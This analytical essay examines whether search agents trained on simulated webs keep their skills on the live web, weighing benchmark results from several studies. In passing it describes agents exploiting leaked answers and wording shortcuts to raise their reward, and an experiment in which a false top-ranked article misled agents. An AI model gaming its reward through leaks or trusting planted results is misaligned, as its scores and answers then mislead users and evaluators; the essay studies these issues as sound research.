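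## Do skills learned on a simulated web hold on the real one?

A search agent eventually has to work on the live web, where rankings change, pages disappear and nobody has checked that the answer can be found. The sim-to-real gap is the performance that an agent trained in simulation loses there. Researchers can measure it by testing one agent with both stored and live search. They can also train one agent with each kind of search and test both on the live web. The second comparison is better evidence about how to train, because a drop in one agent's score may only mean that live search is harder for every agent.

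### Ai2's comparison

For DR Tulu 2, Chen and colleagues trained two agents from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. Both trained for 200 updates on the same questions. One searched local corpora built with DR-Anything, which gathers real web pages around the questions, and the other searched the live web. Both then took three benchmarks with live search:

| Training | Average accuracy on the live web | Gain |
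|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | – |
| Live web | 35.4% | 7.9 points |
| Simulated web | 38.2% | 10.7 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no sim-to-real gap across their three domains. The figures support that, but a lead of 2.8 points is too small to show that simulation trains a better agent. Suppose the benchmarks had 500 questions in total and each agent attempted each question once. The standard error of the difference would be

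$$\sqrt{\frac{0.382 \times 0.618 + 0.354 \times 0.646}{500}} \approx 0.030$$

or 3 points. The true difference could then plausibly be anything from a 3-point deficit to a 9-point lead, and it would take about 2,300 questions to rule out chance. This treats the two agents' results as independent. They faced the same questions, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, but a second pair of training runs might also come out differently.

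The simulated web also closely resembled the real one, because its pages came from live search. An agent that moves to the live web meets far more pages, but mostly of a kind it has seen before. An agent trained on invented pages faces a bigger change when it makes the same move.

Training only in simulation can produce strong results on the live web. The finished DR Tulu 2, which was trained this way, scored 44.6 per cent on BrowseComp, 57.8 per cent on FinSearchComp, a test of financial research, and 39.0 per cent on FrontierScience-Research. It averaged 49.3 over ten benchmarks, against 39.6 for the 30-billion-parameter Tongyi DeepResearch, the best earlier open research agent. Qwen3.5-397B, a general model nearly 100 times as large as DR Tulu 2, averaged only 0.9 points more. Ai2 also reports that as few as 100 questions improved an agent's performance on a new kind of research task.

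### Why earlier agents showed a gap

In February 2026, Wan and colleagues had reported the opposite, that agents trained on static or simulated webs consistently do worse than agents trained on the live one. They compared agents with seven billion parameters on ten benchmarks:

| Agent | Web used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | Simulated by a language model | 18.76 |
| R1-Searcher | Static | 40.78 |
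| Search-R1 | Static | 50.87 |
| DeepResearcher | Live | 56.64 |
| ASearcher | Live | 57.57 |
| Wan and colleagues' base agent | Live | 61.40 |
| WebSailor | Live | 66.80 |
| Wan and colleagues' best agent | Live | 71.07 |

Every live-trained agent has a higher average than every other agent. But the agents come from different teams and also differ in their training questions, rewards, tools and length of training. DeepResearcher trained for 34 steps and the base agent for 320. Such differences can have a large effect. Wan and colleagues trained both of their agents on the live web, and changes to the reward, algorithm, questions and error handling raised the average by 9.7 points, nearly as much as the 10.5 points between Search-R1 and the base agent.

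The result for ZeroSearch looks wrong. It averaged about 28 per cent on the seven ordinary question sets in this test, even though Wan and colleagues had removed faulty questions and an LLM judge graded the answers. Sun and colleagues had reported 34.47 per cent for an agent less than half the size, using live Google search and grading by string comparison. The larger agent should have scored higher, especially with a more lenient grader. Something in the test, such as an unfamiliar prompt or set of tools, may have kept it from working properly.

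The word "consistently" is also too strong. Search-R1 scored 18.69 on GAIA, above the live-trained ASearcher's 16.91. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it scored 11.10, above the 9.6 of Wan and colleagues' base agent. Wan and colleagues also excluded several other agents trained on static or simulated webs because they said such agents do worse, but the comparison was supposed to test that claim.

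Still, some of the gap was probably real. The static agents had trained on old copies of Wikipedia, with questions that one or two searches could often answer, and the harder benchmarks require much more than that. Chen and colleagues also found that a fixed corpus such as Wikipedia was worse for training than the pages DR-Anything gathered. The older results may therefore be due more to narrow corpora and easy questions than to simulation itself.

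### Changing only the search engine

A few other experiments change only the search environment used in training. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) compares two versions of an agent that answers questions about images as well as text, one trained on a local Wikipedia corpus and the other on live Google search. Each version trained for one pass through the data. The live version was 1.88 percentage points more accurate on average across five benchmarks, but local training was 13 times faster. The paper presents this as proof that the agent learned a general search method and didn't memorise one engine's results. One short run of each version can't show that, especially since longer training would give each agent more time to adapt to its own engine.

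In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), an agent trained in a simulator reached an F1 score of 50.3 per cent on WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts on one subject, compared with 45.6 per cent for an agent trained with a live search engine. Some of this gap may come from the simulated run's longer training, since its scores were similar to or slightly above the live run's over the part of training both runs covered.

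Training with Sun and colleagues' best simulator also narrowly beat training with Google. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the web-trained ASearcher did better than the locally trained one on GAIA but worse on xbench-DeepSearch. With a reasonable simulator, the two kinds of training usually differ by a few points, and which one does better varies from study to study.

Another way to check is to test the same agent with two search tools. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took an eight-billion-parameter agent that had been answering from cached documents and connected it to a live search service. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed at 54.3. Its scores were moderately lower on ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench, which depend heavily on search. The paper calls the results strongly consistent, but they agree most closely on benchmarks that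 hardly need search and so can't reveal much about it. The cached documents were also highly relevant, which would raise any agent's scores.

### What the simulator has to get right

*REDSearcher* (2026) lists three requirements for a useful simulator. Its tools must take the same inputs as real ones, so the agent doesn't have to relearn how to search. The corpus must contain all the evidence for each question, including the intermediate facts. The corpus must also be large enough, and contain enough distracting documents, to resemble the web. REDSearcher's corpus has tens of millions of documents, from Wikipedia and from pages saved while its developers were writing the questions.

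When the evidence is incomplete, an outcome reward can reinforce guessing, as it probably did with the training set that Zhao, Ding and colleagues examined. DR-Anything avoids this by starting from the documents, and it uses mined pages as distractors.

A simulator can also make searching too easy. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026), which trains an agent to find and study online videos, argues that simulated results are always cleaner and more predictable than live ones. An agent can then learn to trust the top result without checking it, and it gets no practice at recovering from a failed search. Like shortcuts that rely on leaked answers, this one fails once the conditions change. Shah and Ozgur badly misled agents by putting a false article at the top of their search results, which suggests that the habit of trusting the top result is common.

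*VideoResearchAgent* prepares its agent for the live web with a technique from robotics, where trainers vary the friction or lighting in a simulation so that the real world looks like one more variation. For each search, the retriever collects a pool of candidate videos, and the simulator picks a retrieval condition at random and alters the results to match. The agent therefore has to cope with the misranked, missing or distracting results it would meet on the live web.

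This does make training noisier, because the same query no longer always returns the same results. One rollout in a group of eight may fail only because its search results were worse, and GRPO will still push the policy away from what that rollout did. These errors should average out over many rollouts, but training needs more rollouts than it would with fixed results.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* trains an agent on simulated search snippets designed to leave out details, so the agent has to open pages to find them. Over training, the number of pages it opened per rollout rose from 2.5 to 4.0. For an agent trained on live search, the number fell from 2.5 to 1.5, because real snippets often contained enough information. Both agents reduced their searches from about 5 to about 3.5.

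It isn't obvious which of these habits is better. Opening a page when the snippet gives the answer wastes time, but a snippet can mislead by leaving out context. The simulated agent's higher score suggests that reading more helped on this test. The experiment also shows that agents adapt closely to small features of their search engine, which is a reason to expect a gap whenever the simulator gets such a feature wrong by accident.

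### Should the retriever be weak or strong?

Chen and colleagues' agent became more persistent, and more accurate on the live web, when it trained with a weaker retriever instead of a strong dense one, the type that Search-R1 used. This seems to contradict Jin, Yoon and colleagues, who in 2025 found that stronger retrievers gave more stable learning. They compared three kinds of search engine:

| Search engine in training | What the agent learned |
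|---|---|
| Random, irrelevant results | To stop searching |
| BM25, a keyword retriever | To search often but less efficiently |
| Dense retrievers | To search with more stable progress |

A weak retriever led to more searching in both studies, but they differ in whether the extra searches were useful. Jin, Yoon and colleagues used mostly short factual questions, where a second or third query is often wasted. DR Tulu 2's tasks often take far more searches, and an agent that gives up early on them will fail.

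A calculation shows why a retriever of middling quality might teach persistence best. Suppose the agent needs one page, and each query independently finds it with probability h. After k queries, the chance of having found the page is 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ, of which the kth query added h(1 − h)ᵏ⁻¹.

| Chance that one query finds the page | Found after 1 query | Found after 5 queries | Added by the fifth query |
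|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 6.6 points |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | 60% | 99% | 1.5 points |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | 0.01 points |

The agent is rewarded for persisting only when the retriever often fails but sometimes succeeds. More searching can't raise the reward if the retriever is useless, and a fifth query is rarely worth making if the retriever is excellent, because the first or second nearly always succeeds. A fifth query adds most when h, the chance that a query succeeds, is 20 per cent.

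The same calculation is consistent with the difference in stability. At 10 or 30 per cent, many rollouts succeed or fail by luck, so the rewards show less reliably which queries were good. A trainer might accept this noise to get a more persistent agent, at least for long tasks. Real queries aren't independent, though, and a good agent learns from a failed query how to word the next one.

The findings don't really conflict, because they measure different outcomes on different tasks, and "weak" and "strong" may not mean the same retrievers in both. Jin, Yoon and colleagues also found that trained agents generally coped with a change of retriever at test time and gave better answers with stronger search engines. That fits a policy of training with a mediocre retriever and deploying with a good one. To confirm it, someone would have to train versions of one agent with different retrievers, on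 both short and long tasks, then test every version on the live web.

### Training in a world of fictional people

If agents learn a general search method, they should be able to learn it from pages that contain no real facts. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, September 2026) tests this with pages generated entirely by fixed rules, whereas SearchGym used a language model to write the pages of its invented world. A program creates fictional people, links them by family and friendship, and fills in a template article about each one. Another set of rules builds questions of up to seven hops, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" Each question is also converted into a query in Prolog, a logic programming language, which returns every correct answer, so the reference answers contain no mistakes.

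Kabra and colleagues trained four small models with GRPO on about 55,000 of these questions, using Search-R1's prompt format and the same retriever model. They tested the agents on six sets of multi-hop questions, each with its own corpus of Wikipedia text or a fictional equivalent. Scores rose for every model on every set, by a factor of about 1.7 on the three older sets and 2.2 on the three newer ones. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA and from 16.2 to 35.4 on FRAMES, whose questions need up to 15 hops.

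Some of these gains probably come from learning the format. The untrained Llama model scored only 16.8 on HotpotQA, which suggests that it often failed to use the search tool properly. Training in almost any environment with the same tool would have helped correct this, so a comparison with real training questions is more informative. Kabra and colleagues trained the same models on an equal number of questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. This training produced higher scores on the three question sets based on Wikipedia from the same period. On the newer sets, its lead shrank for every model and disappeared for the two Qwen models.

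They attribute this to memory. An agent that trains on Wikipedia can earn some of its reward by recalling facts, which helps on other questions about the same facts. Training on fictional people prevents this. To test the explanation, they used SynthWorlds, which has one set of questions about real things and a matching set about fictional ones. A model that relies on memory should do better on the real set.

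| Model | Real, before | Fictional, before | Real, after | Fictional, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 17.7 | 9.9 | 34.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 23.6 | 15.6 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 8.6 | 3.8 | 30.8 | 27.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.3 | 10.3 | 26.7 | 18.3 |

For the Qwen models, training in the fictional world closed the difference between the two sets, while training on real questions preserved or widened it. Llama's difference only fell from 4.8 to 3.8 points, and Phi's grew from 7.0 to 8.4, so the table doesn't support Kabra and colleagues' claim that the effect is general. Training in the fictional world may teach some models to depend on what they find, but it doesn't do so reliably.

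The agents learned a shortcut here too. When Kabra and colleagues varied the kind of question, plain chains of relationships accounted for most of the benefit, and comparison questions helped with real comparison questions. Questions with extra constraints, such as a person's rare attributes, made the agents worse. The agents learned to copy the rare attribute into a single query, which found the right article at once, so they stopped breaking questions into steps. This hurt them on real questions, which needed to be broken into steps. The shortcut is the wording leak described earlier, this time in a world with perfect reference answers and no real facts.

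None of these tests used the live web. The test corpora consisted of the passages that answer the questions and some distracting ones, and the retriever was better than the one used in training. The study is good evidence that an agent can learn to follow chains of facts from very artificial pages. But the fictional articles have no advertisements, contradictions or copied errors, so the agent could not learn to deal with them.

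### Tuning in a simulator, then training on the live web

Trainers can also use a simulator without relying on it to teach the final skills. *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compares its simulator to a wind tunnel, which engineers use to choose a design before the aircraft flies.

Li and colleagues' simulator has an offline copy of Wikipedia, questions written from it, and imitations of the real tools. They use the simulator to choose training settings and test changes to the reward, because a bad choice does little harm there, and then do the final training run with live tools. They report that reward and accuracy followed similar trends in both environments, and that changes which stabilised learning in the simulator also did so with live search.

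In the live run, software between the agent and the web limits the rate of requests, stores results, retries failed calls and switches to another data source if one goes down. Li and colleagues say this makes the tools look deterministic to the agent, so their "real" environment has some of the regularity of a simulated one. The agent works with live pages but gets little practice with outages.

The finished 30-billion-parameter agent scored 35.3 on BrowseComp and 30.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 30.0 and 29.8. DR Tulu 2, with four billion parameters and no live training, has since beaten the agent's BrowseComp score, though it started from a newer model.

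This method needs less from the simulator than DR-Anything does. The simulator only has to rank the options in the same order as the live web would, even if all its scores are too high. REDSearcher uses its simulator for early experiments for the same reason. But shortcuts can make the ranking wrong. A change to the reward might look harmless on a clean copy of Wikipedia, then encourage the agent to look for reprinted answers on the live web. Teams using this method therefore need to audit the live run separately. They also still pay for live search, and they lose the security that OpenAI sought by cutting off live access during training.

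### What does a good live-web score prove?

Testing an agent on the live web is a good way to find shortcuts that depend on one corpus. For example, if the live web had no table like the invented debt table, an agent that relied on it would have to read the filings or fail. A high reward in simulation with a low score on live search is good reason to look for a leak.

More general habits carry over to the real web. An agent that has learned to paste a question's rarest phrase into a query will still do well on benchmark questions whose writers borrowed phrases from their sources. One that has learned to look for ready-made answers may find them, as the agent in Wang and colleagues' tests did for almost a quarter of the questions in one medical set.

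In Pang and colleagues' experiment, leaks in 11.2 per cent of rollouts added about 5 points to an agent's overall accuracy. If two agents find leaks equally often and gain equally from them, both scores rise by the same amount and the difference between them doesn't change. But if one agent found leaks on 11.2 per cent of questions and the other on 5 per cent, with the same effect per question, the first would gain an extra 2.8 points. That equals the lead of Ai2's simulated training over live training. There is no evidence that leaks caused that lead. Pang and colleagues' figures come from another agent and other questions, and it isn't clear which of Ai2's agents would have gained more from leaks. Still, a modest difference in how often agents find leaks could produce a lead of a few points on the live web. A fair comparison requires blocking the same pages for both agents and checking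 their rollouts for leaks that the block missed.

Live scores are also hard to reproduce because the web changes between tests. If an agent's score rises, the agent or the search engine may have improved, or someone may have posted the answers online.

Tests on a fixed set of documents remove most of these uncertainties. BrowseComp-Plus takes questions from BrowseComp, provides one such set to search, and marks the supporting documents for each question. Every agent searches the same pages, and researchers can check whether a wrong answer came from failing to find the evidence or from misreading it. They can also scan the whole set for leaks before the test.

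Researchers can also change the retriever and the agent separately. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 55.9 per cent with BM25 and 70.1 per cent with a strong dense retriever, which let it make fewer searches. This 14-point difference from the retriever alone is larger than most of the differences between training methods in this section. In a live test, the search company controls the retriever, so researchers could not have separated its effect from the agent's.

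Testing an agent on a fixed corpus can't settle whether its skills transfer to the live web, because the corpus is another simulated web. It lacks pages published after it was collected, and its search tool never fails. The model may also have memorised the answers, so a closed-book test is needed too. Once researchers release a test corpus, somebody may train an agent on it, and any shortcut the agent learned there would also work in the test.

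Running the same agents on both kinds of test would help to separate these explanations. If the relative scores of Ai2's two agents stayed roughly the same on a fixed corpus without leaks, leaked answers would be unlikely to explain the live-web result. If the agent trained on live search moved ahead, the other agent might have benefited more from leaks, or the live-trained agent might work better with that particular retriever. Finding out would require reading the rollouts.
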